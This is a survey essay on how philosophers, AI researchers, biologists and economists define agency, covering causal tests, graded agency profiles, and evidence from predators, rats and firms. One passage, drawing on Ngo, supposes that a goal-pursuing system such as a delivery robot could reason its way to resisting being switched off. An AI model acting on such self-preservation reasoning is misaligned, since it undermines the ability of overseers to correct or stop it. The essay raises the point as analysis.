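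Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, extended the argument to living things in the discussion below *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), a forum post that summarises the paper. He argued that people would have different spinal reflexes if they had evolved under different conditions, so a reflex gets its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt by themselves, such as people, who can adjust to a new environment without evolving again. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

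The distinction is useful because almost any manufactured object becomes part of an agent once we include its makers. When the heater changes, the thermostat's designers do all the adapting. The case for counting a training process as part of the agent is better, since the training process finds the policy, and developers often couldn't have written that policy by hand.

### A language model that hears about the change

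Suppose a language model with fixed parameters plays the mouse in a text game and has been choosing "right". It then receives a message that the ice now usually sends the mouse the wrong way, and it switches to "left". Has its policy changed?

The model's policy hasn't changed if "policy" means the rule that turns everything the model has read into its next action. Training fixed that rule, and the message is one more input to it, like the sight of the cheese for the trained program. But if "policy" means the model's way of choosing between left and right in this game, it has changed, because the model adapts during the conversation, which works like a short training process.

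The first answer would also rule out people as agents, because we could describe a person as a fixed rule that turns a lifetime of experiences into the next action, and a person described that way would never change policy. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can easily tell people, in ordinary language, that their actions now have different effects. If a message can make a person aware of such a change, there seems to be no reason it couldn't do the same for a model. So a model that switches for the right reason passes the test, at least during the conversation.

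Even if the model switches, it may do so for the wrong reason. Ward (2025) warns in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that language models may adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. The mouse game offers a way to check. A model that responds to effects should return to "right" when it learns that the cheese has moved as well. It should ignore news about the ice if the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. Rewording the messages without changing their meaning should not affect its choice.

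Experiments with language-model agents have mostly used practical tasks. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They changed something that each task's known solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The instructions stayed the same and didn't mention the change. The figures below are success rates. GPT-5.5 did best on the original tasks in all three sets.

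| Set of tasks | Seven-model average, original | Seven-model average, changed | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

The remaining successes matter more for the question of agency than these large drops do. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original solution fail, so a system that repeated it would have failed every changed task. On average, the models retained between about three-fifths and seven-tenths of their earlier success, and much of that must have come from changing their approach. The weaker ones often saw evidence of the change but kept trying what had already failed. When the instructions described the change without saying what to do about it, the models recovered a substantial part of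 the lost performance, so some of the failures came from not working out what had changed.

Other tests show uneven adaptation. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to cross a grid whose rules could shift partway through. Some kept to their first guesses about the hidden rules even after a shift, while others checked more often. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a test of Centaur, a language model meant to stand in for human participants in psychology experiments. One of two options paid off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 trials the odds swapped. Centaur moved only weakly away from the option that had paid off more often, and in some runs it didn't move away at all. Nobody told Centaur about the swap, so it had to notice the change as well as respond to it.

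### Objections

**The result depends on which variables the modeller includes.** Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if they leave out the readings instead, it becomes the utility. Each label makes sense for a particular question. This fits the view of Abel and colleagues that all judgements about agency depend on a frame of reference.

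The division between ordinary variables and mechanisms causes more trouble. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a diagram of the same mouse can include or omit mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only when they are included. In the forum discussion, Ryan Carey asked how to find this division in a physical system, where it may be unclear what counts as a policy. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them. Everitt replied that repetition supplies the division, as it does with the slot machines. This works for a mouse that goes through the same maze a hundred times, but it helps much less with a government deciding whether to go to war.

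**Under the causal account, a system either is an agent or is not.** A mouse that adapts to one change in twenty and a person who adapts to nearly all of them both count as agents. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score instead, but only for the situations a system actually meets. They suggest that scoring behaviour after an experimenter intervenes might help to separate true goals from outcomes that merely coincided with them, but leave this to later work.

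*Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues that shares several authors with the original paper, breaks adaptation down into parts that researchers could measure separately: how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and which changes in its environment or goals it can handle. The essay also borrows Dennett's four kinds of agent, which adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. It places language models in the last group, partly because people can teach them in a prompt. Looking at these parts separately seems a better way to treat the results above than asking whether GPT-5.5 is an agent, because a system can adapt quickly to a change that someone describes but be poor at discovering one.

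**The system has to know about the change.** A firm that hasn't heard that its customers now care more about prices will keep charging the same amount. It may still be an agent, so a system can fail the test simply because it wasn't informed. Experimenters therefore have to inform the system, which may take one sentence for a person and many trials for a mouse. If retraining counts as informing, even a frozen policy passes the test. Verdicts are arbitrary unless experimenters state how the system learned of the change and how long it had to respond. For example, "this model adapts within one message" is testable in a way that "this model is an agent" isn't.

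**The method may require too many experiments.** The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, and an experimenter may have to test each pair under many settings of all the other variables. This is manageable for a simulated mouse but infeasible for a company. Everitt replied that the account is mainly meant to clarify concepts, and that its value hardly depends on whether practical algorithms exist.

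### How later work has used the definition

Kenton and colleagues first used their method to check other researchers' diagrams. Earlier work had proposed a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change those opinions. But developers usually build such a model from records of how people reacted to past recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to how it influences people, which the original diagram didn't show.

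Ward makes agency one of three necessary conditions for AI personhood, along with self-awareness and an ability to understand other minds. Under Ward's definition, a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. This definition allows for degrees of agency and is harder to satisfy than the original. A chess program that adapts only within chess would have little agency.

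Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, also define agency as a matter of degree, but they add that a system must internally represent how its actions relate to outcomes. It must also act toward an objective and adapt when those relations change. A thermostat does not meet these requirements. A language model meets them at a modest level because it adapts to its context without changing its parameters. The paper ranks adaptation by how deep the change goes, so it places a robot gripper that updates its parameters after failed grasps above the language model, even though the gripper may need many failures to learn what a model can pick up from one message.

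*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the account to groups. Its starting example is the actor-critic design, common in reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents here, an actor whose objective is high predictions and a critic whose objective is accurate ones. Neither has the reward as its objective, yet the whole system pursues it. Kenton and colleagues had noted that a coarser diagram with a single reward-seeking agent was also accurate, but did not explain why. To explain this, Jørgensen and colleagues propose that several agents form a collective agent when a simpler model, with one decision-maker in place of many, still correctly represents how the system responds to changes.

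The causal account also faces the old problem that a constant utility function makes any behaviour optimal. Under this account, an agent is therefore non-trivial only if its behaviour differs in at least two of the situations an experimenter could create. The rock in the pipe does the same thing in all of them, so it can only be a trivial agent.

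## Stricter accounts: inner abilities, living bodies and social roles

A mouse that turns left when someone moves the cheese can pass the causal test, no matter how little it understands about cheese or itself. Many writers think agency requires more. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a weak and a strong notion of agency. A weak agent runs without direct human intervention, communicates, reacts to its surroundings and takes the initiative. A strong agent also has humanlike states, such as beliefs, intentions and obligations. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Inference* that AI researchers mostly kept the weak notion. Critics of the weak notion have since proposed adding particular mental abilities, a body that keeps itself alive, or a place among people who hold one another to account.

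### Six abilities that come in degrees

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, wanted to know which AI systems might seek power as a means to their goals. He found utility functions no help, since nearly any behaviour maximises one. He thought Dennett's method works only when the observer already has a good idea which goals to expect, which is hard to come by for a neural network with a trillion parameters. He also wanted to cover systems that try to reach a goal and do it badly, so he looked at how a system thinks and listed six abilities:

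- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A physics model trained on impersonal data might describe everything except itself.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system might consider only plans for splitting a question into smaller questions.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. People often don't, for example when they refuse to lie whatever the result.
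- **Scale:** effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice.
- **Coherence:** all of it works toward the plan it judges best. People with conflicting desires fall short of this.
- **Flexibility:** it revises its plans when circumstances change. One member of a team of AI systems might be able to carry out the team's plan but not to rethink it.

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these abilities. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. He offers the list as a starting point, not a precise definition. He also says a group could have the abilities to a greater degree than any of its members.

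He doubted that agency comes automatically with intelligence. The human visual system does very sophisticated work without pursuing goals of its own, and he could imagine language models answering questions that no human can answer while lacking all six abilities. But he expected commercial pressure to favour agentic systems, because they would be more useful. That expectation has held up well, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to carry out long tasks with tools. The leading products are therefore no longer a good test of whether a system built only to answer questions would stay passive.

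### Lists that include effects on the world

All six of Ngo's abilities concern what happens inside a system. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) also consider a system's effects, because they are interested in the damage it might do. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination: underspecification (it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so), directness of impact (it affects the world without a human in between), goal-directedness (it acts as if designed for a measurable objective) and long-term planning (it makes decisions that depend on one another or looks far ahead). In their example, a person who uses a search engine to review the research on a subject has to type the queries, read the papers and write the text, whereas a more agentic system does all of this once it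 is given the subject.

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) adopts two of these characteristics, impact and planning, in a profile of agency with five dimensions. The minimum for goal-directedness is very low. Dung uses Dennett's test, which bacteria and chess engines pass but pocket calculators don't. A system scores higher if it works out the value of each action from the outcomes it expects, so the delivery robot that recalculates its route scores higher than the one that looks up stored values. Autonomy means starting to act without a prompt and, at higher levels, relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge. The most demanding dimension is intentionality, or acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can revise and combine with different goals, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

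Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their *Nature* article, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), keeps the same four. The lists overlap as follows:

| What the system can do | Ngo | Chan and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
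| Aim at outcomes | Consequentialism | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity |
| Look ahead | Planning, scale | Long-term planning | Planning | Part of goal complexity |
| Work without detailed direction | – | Underspecification | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Affect the world | – | Directness of impact | Efficacy | Efficacy |
| Adjust to change | Flexibility | – | Part of autonomy | Part of goal complexity |
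| Understand itself or its reasons | Self-awareness | – | Intentionality | – |
| Act as one unified system | Coherence | – | – | – |
| Handle many kinds of task | – | – | – | Generality |

Some of the agreement is only verbal, because these accounts use the word "autonomy" differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as acting without outside direction. A chess engine whose programmers wrote all its rules for judging positions is fairly autonomous in this sense, since nobody tells it which move to make, but Dung would rate its autonomy low because it learned nothing for itself. Chan and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from agency. They call many factory robots autonomous because the robots run for long periods without an operator, but deny that they have agency because they affect only the product in front of them.

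### Scoring a chess program and a coding agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide each dimension into levels from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy levels from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 3 a system does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at level 4 it does everything alone under certain circumstances.

Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on the kind of environment. Impact can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment can be simulated (like a board game), mediated (where people carry out or act on what the system produces) or physical. If we number the impacts and the environments from 1 to 3 in that order, the efficacy level is their sum minus 1. A system that can only observe has level 0.

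The last two rows below apply Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's published levels to a chess program and a 2026 coding agent, neither of which was among the systems they scored in 2025. In this example, a developer gives the coding agent a bug report and access to a company's software. The agent finds the fault, edits several files, runs the tests and submits the change to a human reviewer.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
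|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Chess program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding agent with a reviewer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The chess program matches AlphaGo. It chooses every move, but a person starts the game. It can affect only the board. It pursues a single goal through a long sequence of actions, and it can't do anything except play chess. The coding agent has to balance and order many subgoals, such as fixing the fault without breaking other features, and it works with code, plain language and logic.

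If the company lets the coding agent release its changes without review, its autonomy rises to 4. Its efficacy is harder to score because none of the scheme's environments fits a live payment system. The system isn't a simulation, no person stands between the agent and the customers' money, and the agent handles no physical objects. If we treat the environment as physical because the effects persist and may be irreversible, the agent's efficacy is 4. The model's parameters haven't changed, which illustrates Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's point that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

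The efficacy formula also produces some odd rankings. A thermostat has a small impact on a physical environment, so it gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as the reviewed coding agent and more than AlphaGo. This ranking is defensible as a measure of effects, since a faulty thermostat can let pipes freeze, while AlphaGo affects only a game of go. But it depends on treating one step up in environment as equal to one step up in impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as a rough guide whose weights may need adjusting.

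Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. On these scores, the rule places the coding agent above the chess program. It cannot rank AlphaGo against ChatGPT-3.5, because AlphaGo has more autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher on the rest. Adding up the levels would give totals of 7 and 10, but nobody has shown that one level of autonomy should count the same as one level of generality.

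Assigning the levels also takes judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define level 3 of goal complexity as breaking a complex goal into subgoals. They assign ChatGPT-3.5 this level, though they remark that it lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. As a more concrete measure, they suggest how long people typically need for the tasks a system can complete reliably.

Profiles of agency still need a minimum threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something without a goal isn't an agent, and Dung requires minimal goal-directedness before a system can score on any other dimension. Seeing the thermostat's profile won't persuade someone who doubts that it has a goal.

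### Three criteria and a maze

Wilson and colleagues try to recover part of the strong notion with a definition precise enough to compute. They work in active inference, the tradition in neuroscience that treats goals as preferred observations. They require that an agent acts on its own beliefs and desires (intentionality), that it acts sensibly given its model of the world (rationality), and that an observer can trace its actions back to those beliefs and desires (explainability). Someone who turns on the light to get to the fridge, because she is hungry and believes the fridge is in the kitchen, meets all three criteria.

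One account measures agency by empowerment, the largest amount of information that a system's choice of action could carry about what it observes next. If a system has n actions and their possible results never overlap, its empowerment is log₂ n bits. In one example, a simulated animal can go left, go right or visit a cue. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an electric shock is on the other side. The animal can't leave either side once it gets there. The cue shows where the cheese is.

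- **At the start,** left and right both mean an even chance of cheese or shock, so the animal can't tell their results apart and they count as one action. With the cue, that makes two, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- **In a trap,** every action leads to the same observation, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- **After the cue,** the animal can expect a different result from each of its three actions, and log₂ 3 is about 1.585 bits.

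Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, low and high agency. The same animal can go from 1 bit to 1.585 bits by visiting the cue, and then to 0 by taking the cheese, so the number depends as much on where the animal is as on what kind of animal it is. The measure also depends on how the observer lists the possible observations. In a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues add that if the score counted only what the animal would actually choose, an animal that loves cheese would always get 0, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese.

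Their third criterion has a different weakness, because a person whose motives nobody can work out is still an agent. Active inference models pass easily because their designers write down every belief and preference as an explicit probability, while a large neural network might act for similar reasons that nobody has yet found inside it. Requiring only that beliefs and desires cause the action, whether or not anyone has traced them, would repeat what intentionality already covers.

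### Goals that matter to the system itself

In *Defining Agency* (2009), the philosophers and cognitive scientists Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for agency. An agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. It helps produce its interactions with those surroundings rather than only undergoing them. It also regulates what it does by its own norms, so its actions can succeed or fail by a standard that nobody else supplied. This third condition gives a reason not to call a chess program an agent, because its goal comes from its programmers. Abel and colleagues built on these conditions when they argued that agency depends on a frame of reference.

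A bacterium swimming toward sugar shows where such a standard could come from. The sugar fuels the chemistry that rebuilds the bacterium's membrane and the filaments it swims with. If it swims the wrong way for long enough, it stops existing, which is a failure whether or not anyone observes it. A candle flame also keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, but it doesn't respond when the wax runs low. In 2018 the philosopher Alvaro Moreno likewise tied minimal agency to systems that maintain themselves.

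The delivery robot fails this test even if it plans well. Arriving an hour late does the robot no harm. The delay is a failure only by the owner's standard, and the owner could replace that standard with one that rewards lateness. A robot that drives to a charger when its battery runs low comes closer, but it doesn't build or repair its own parts, and an engineer chose the rule about the battery. The roboticist Tim Smithers made a similar distinction in the 1990s. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) explains that Smithers required autonomous behaviour to originate in the system itself, while for Russell and Norvig it doesn't much matter who chose the goal.

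This account has an advantage over the economic and interpretive ones, whose users have to choose a list of outcomes before they can test anything. For a living thing, the relevant outcomes are those that affect its survival. The account also explains why the bacterium, unlike the lectern, seems to have a stake in what happens.

Dung replies that an account of agency should not require a system to have a particular origin or be made of a particular material. Otherwise we would have to deny agency to a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human being, which he finds implausible. An account that excludes machines from the start also can't be used to describe how one AI system differs from another. Defenders of the biological account can accept some of this. Their norms depend on how a system maintains itself now, not on its history, so an artificial cell that rebuilt itself could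 qualify. But they still require an agent to have something at stake.

The source of a system's goal often makes no difference to predicting or controlling the system. Someone playing against a chess program has to protect her queen whether or not losing would be bad for the program. People adopt goals from employers and parents and pursue them with great ingenuity. A borrowed goal can even lead to self-protection because, according to Ngo, staying in existence helps with a wide range of goals. A delivery robot that plans well enough could work out that it won't deliver any parcels after someone switches it off. The biological account is more useful for deciding whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself, which prediction doesn't settle.

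### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle object to treating agency as a property of an individual system, whether or not it comes in degrees. They hold that people attribute agency to one another and to things in social life, and that doing so involves deciding who is accountable for what happened. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask how much agency a model contains. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and they dismiss Chan and colleagues' talk of increasing agency as nonsensical.

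They instead adopt a two-part scheme by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers praise or blame from others, the right to act in a certain way, and the duty to do so. Both can be spread over several people and machines. A person on foot controls her own steps and is responsible for them, but after a crash involving a self-driving car, people argue about whether the person behind the wheel or the manufacturer is responsible.

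Timaite and Castelle used this scheme to examine six influential definitions of agents from the 1990s. All six included control and designing one's behaviour. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability, the expectation that an agent will return a favour. They also cite a study in which only some of the people who had talked with a chatbot regarded it as an agent. They worry that companies benefit from calling their products agents, because the word can shift blame from the developers to an opaque neural network.

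Chan and colleagues anticipated this worry. They separate agency from responsibility and point out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is an agent. They chose the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They also argue that anyone who rules out machine agency in advance won't notice when people hand over their own agency to machines. Their distinction answers the charge of confusion, but a company's lawyers could still blur it.

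The social account also has a difficulty, because control, design and anticipation are capacities that some systems have more of than others. A program that can foresee how a customer will react differs from one that can't, before anyone praises or blames either. Dung adds that superficial features such as physical appearance strongly influence which machines people credit with minds, so a friendly-looking robot that follows a script may seem more of an agent than an unseen trading program that adapts to its rivals.

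The social account is strongest on liability. A court can't decide who should pay for a customer's deleted records just by knowing how well the coding agent that deleted them plans. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of thirty widely used products, found that individual developers often control only some of what goes into an agent, so it is unclear who is accountable for the risks, and scoring the model alone would not resolve this.

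### Restricting the word, and official definitions

Software companies now apply "agent" to so many products that some researchers think the word is no longer informative. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted*, argues that this vagueness makes it harder to evaluate systems, reproduce research and write policy. Bent would reserve the word for systems that meet minimum conditions. Researchers would describe those systems by how they interact with their environment, learn, act autonomously, handle complex goals and stay consistent over time.

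The complaint dates back to at least 1997, when Stan Franklin and Art Graesser published "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" Their definition required a system to act over time in pursuit of its own agenda. It didn't settle how the word is used, and another definition may not either. But Bent's proposal, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, and the AI Agent Index all list autonomy, complex goals and interaction with an environment. The Index used these features, along with generality, to decide which products were agentic enough to include. Researchers can report these features separately even if they never agree on where agency begins.

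Official definitions borrow from the graded lists and set the threshold low. The OECD's February 2026 definition of an AI agent includes adapting and using tools as needed, but not planning. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD also distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", terms the industry uses interchangeably.

Legal definitions are broader still. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system, not an AI agent, as one that operates with some level of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to show that a system represents its goal. In the United States, most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start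 an action or respond to electronic records without human review. An online shop's script that accepts orders automatically is an agent under this definition, although it has no plan, no model of its customers and nothing at stake. The low threshold suits the statute's purpose of making the shop's contracts binding even when no employee has read them.

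## Must the agent itself plan? Evidence from firms, predators and game players

The usual examples of agency under the working definition are a hunting predator, a firm seeking profit and a player trying to win. The definition requires all three to plan, but habits and simple rules can also produce purposeful behaviour. Biologists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run studies that help distinguish planning from habits and simple rules.

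### The falcon's steering rule

A falcon chasing a duck has to fly to where the duck is going to be. A planner could estimate the duck's distance, speed and direction, project its path and pick a meeting point. Most guided missiles use a simpler method called proportional navigation. The missile measures how fast the direction to its target is changing and turns N times as fast:

turning rate = N × rate of change of the direction to the target

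Suppose a duck is 100 metres due north of a falcon and flying east at 10 metres per second, while the falcon flies north at 20 metres per second. The direction to the duck swings east at 10/100 = 0.1 radians per second, or about 5.7 degrees per second. If N is 2.6, the falcon turns east 2.6 times as fast, at about 15 degrees per second. As it turns, its eastward speed gets closer to the duck's, so the direction to the duck changes more slowly and the falcon turns more gently. Once that direction stops changing while the gap is still closing, the two birds are on a collision course. The falcon reaches this course without knowing the duck's distance or speed.

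*Terminal attack trajectories of peregrine falcons* (Brighton, Thomas and Taylor, 2017) tested whether real falcons fly like this. The researchers put GPS receivers and cameras on eight captive peregrines, which attacked food lures thrown into the air by a falconer or towed erratically by a small remote-controlled aircraft. For each of 55 attack passes, they looked for the N that made a simulated falcon follow the real one's path most closely. They did the same for a rival rule, under which a falcon turns faster the further its heading is from the target. Proportional navigation reproduced at least the last two seconds of 46 passes with an average error of no more than 1 percent of the distance flown. The rival rule did so for 35.

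The falcons' median N was 2.6. Missiles typically use 3 to 5, and in theory 3 requires the least steering effort against a target that doesn't manoeuvre. The falcons' lower value makes sense because the rule multiplies any error in the bird's estimate by N. Taylor said in KAXE's *Peregrine falcons attack like missiles to grab prey midair, scientists find* (2017) that falcons do no complicated computations about where the target will be, though it almost looks as if they do.

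The rule may not depend on hunting experience. *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law* (Brighton, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) found that it also fits captive-bred gyrfalcons on their first flights against robotic targets. The gyrfalcons' N was lower than the peregrines', so they turned more slowly and took longer paths.

### The dragonfly's predictions

Dragonflies catch their prey about 95 percent of the time, usually in less than half a second. Biologists used to think that dragonflies steered much as missiles do. Matteo Mischiati and colleagues (2015) tested this by putting reflective markers on dragonflies' heads and bodies and filming them with high-speed cameras as they chased a fruit fly or a bead on a pulley. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose Janelia campus ran the experiment, reports that the dragonflies made structured turns even when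 the prey's path didn't change, lining themselves up to strike from below.

When the dragonfly's body rotates in these turns, the image of the prey should slide across its eyes. The dragonflies turned their heads to cancel this movement with a lag of about 4 milliseconds, but took about 50 milliseconds to react when the prey itself swerved. The head movements were therefore too fast to be reactions to a slipping image, so the dragonfly must have predicted the effect of its own turn.

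Mischiati and colleagues inferred that the dragonfly uses three internal models. A forward model predicts how its body will move when its muscles act. An inverse model determines which muscle commands would produce a desired movement. The third model predicts the prey's movement. The head follows the prey's predicted position, and the angle between head and body then guides the body's turns. The dragonfly uses vision to respond to unexpected events. Most of the manoeuvres were unrelated to changes in the prey's motion, according to the University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature*.

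The flight path alone would not have revealed this. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a review, notes that dragonflies' paths fit several other strategies about as well as they fit proportional navigation. The falcon study relied mainly on paths, so it has the same weakness. Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, explain that when prey moves smoothly, its position a moment ago is almost as good a guide as a forecast. They therefore projected moving dots above rainbow trout and made the dots change direction suddenly just before the fish struck.

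The trout needed about 42 milliseconds to respond, yet they came within 1.5 centimetres of the dot in about 92 percent of 112 trials. Simulated fish that used proportional navigation with the same delay did significantly worse at every value of N, turning too late when N was low and overshooting when it was high. The simulation that matched the trout's success extended the dot's path in a straight line to make up for the delay, predicted the fish's own movement separately, and steered toward the dot's predicted position. Falcons might forecast in the same way. The lures in the 2017 experiment swerved, but GPS readings taken five times a second were too coarse to measure the birds' reaction times.

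Dragonflies and trout predict what will happen, but nobody has shown that they plan by comparing the predicted results of several possible attacks. Even a dragonfly's decision to hunt seems to follow rules. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, found that perched dragonflies mostly ignore prey unless its apparent size and speed fall within a certain combined range. The dragonflies time their take-off by predicting when the prey will pass overhead. So a dragonfly has a world model, at least of its own body and of the next fraction of a second, but it isn't known to plan with it.

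### Rats that stop pressing and rats that don't

Psychologists can test whether an animal does something for the sake of its result by training it to work for a reward, making it dislike the reward in a different setting, and seeing whether it still works. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. The lever produced sugar pellets, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. One group of rats then ate the pellets and got an injection that made them ill, so they came to dislike the pellets. The control group learned to dislike the free food instead.

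In the final test the rats could press the lever, but no food came out. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats that disliked the pellets pressed less than the control group. The test itself could not have taught them that pressing now led to something nasty, so they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are disgusting.

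A rat that keeps pressing anyway is acting out of habit. It would refuse the pellet if offered it, but its pressing no longer depends on how much it values the pellet. The delivery robot that recalculates its route and the one that looks up stored values differ in much the same way.

The same rat can switch between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when rats press freely through long sessions. In another experiment, the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, and only about half of the tones brought food. After more than a thousand rewards, those rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets, so their pressing had not become a habit. When every tone brought food, it did. Bouton suspects that animals stop paying attention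 to what they are doing when the reward is predictable. He also cites evidence that a surprise or new surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again.

A rat that passes this test uses some model of what the lever does, but it may not be planning. It could lose interest in pressing without considering other actions. Balleine and colleagues also found that devaluation can affect only part of a sequence. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After a single bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first about as often as before. The first declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar water again. A planner that knew it no longer wanted the sugar water would have cut back on both. Balleine and colleagues think the second action depends partly on a more automatic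 attraction to nearby food, while the first depends on how good the rats have found the food.

### Firms that miss profits

Managers clearly make plans, but their plans and models may not be good enough to explain what the firm does. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 14 plants and four more months helping them adopt 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and tracking yarn stocks. Six other plants got only the diagnosis. Productivity in the first group rose by 17 percent within a year, and Bloom and colleagues estimated that each plant's annual profit rose by more than $300,000.

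The owners wanted profit but had missed out on it for years. Bloom and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would increase profit. Competition had not forced them to improve either. A firm's size depended more on how many male relatives the owner could use as managers than on how well the firm was run. This weakens Friedman's argument that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit.

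Large companies with plenty of data also fail to maximize profit. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied prices at 73 chains of food stores, drugstores and general retailers. Most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though incomes and local competition varied widely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million in profit a year by not adjusting its prices to local demand.

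A small example shows how a chain could overlook such a loss. Suppose it has two stores, where customers buy 100 − p and 80 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 20. With separate prices of 60 and 50, the chain makes a profit of 1,600 + 900 = 2,500. The best single price is 55, which yields 1,575 + 875 = 2,450. Charging a single price lowers profit by only 2 percent and saves managers the trouble of setting prices store by store.

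People in the industry often mentioned inertia to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, but also concern for the brand. If customers resent paying more than people in the next town, uniform prices might earn more in the long run than the estimate suggests. Average prices also differed between chains roughly as profit maximisation would predict. Each chain seems to respond to its customers as a whole and largely ignore local differences.

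### A market without planners

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed that a market can be efficient even when its traders do little planning. They simulated markets in which programs made random bids and offers. In one version, the programs could not trade at a loss, so a buyer that valued an item at 100 bid a random amount up to 100. In another, they had no such limit. Business students traded in the same markets for comparison.

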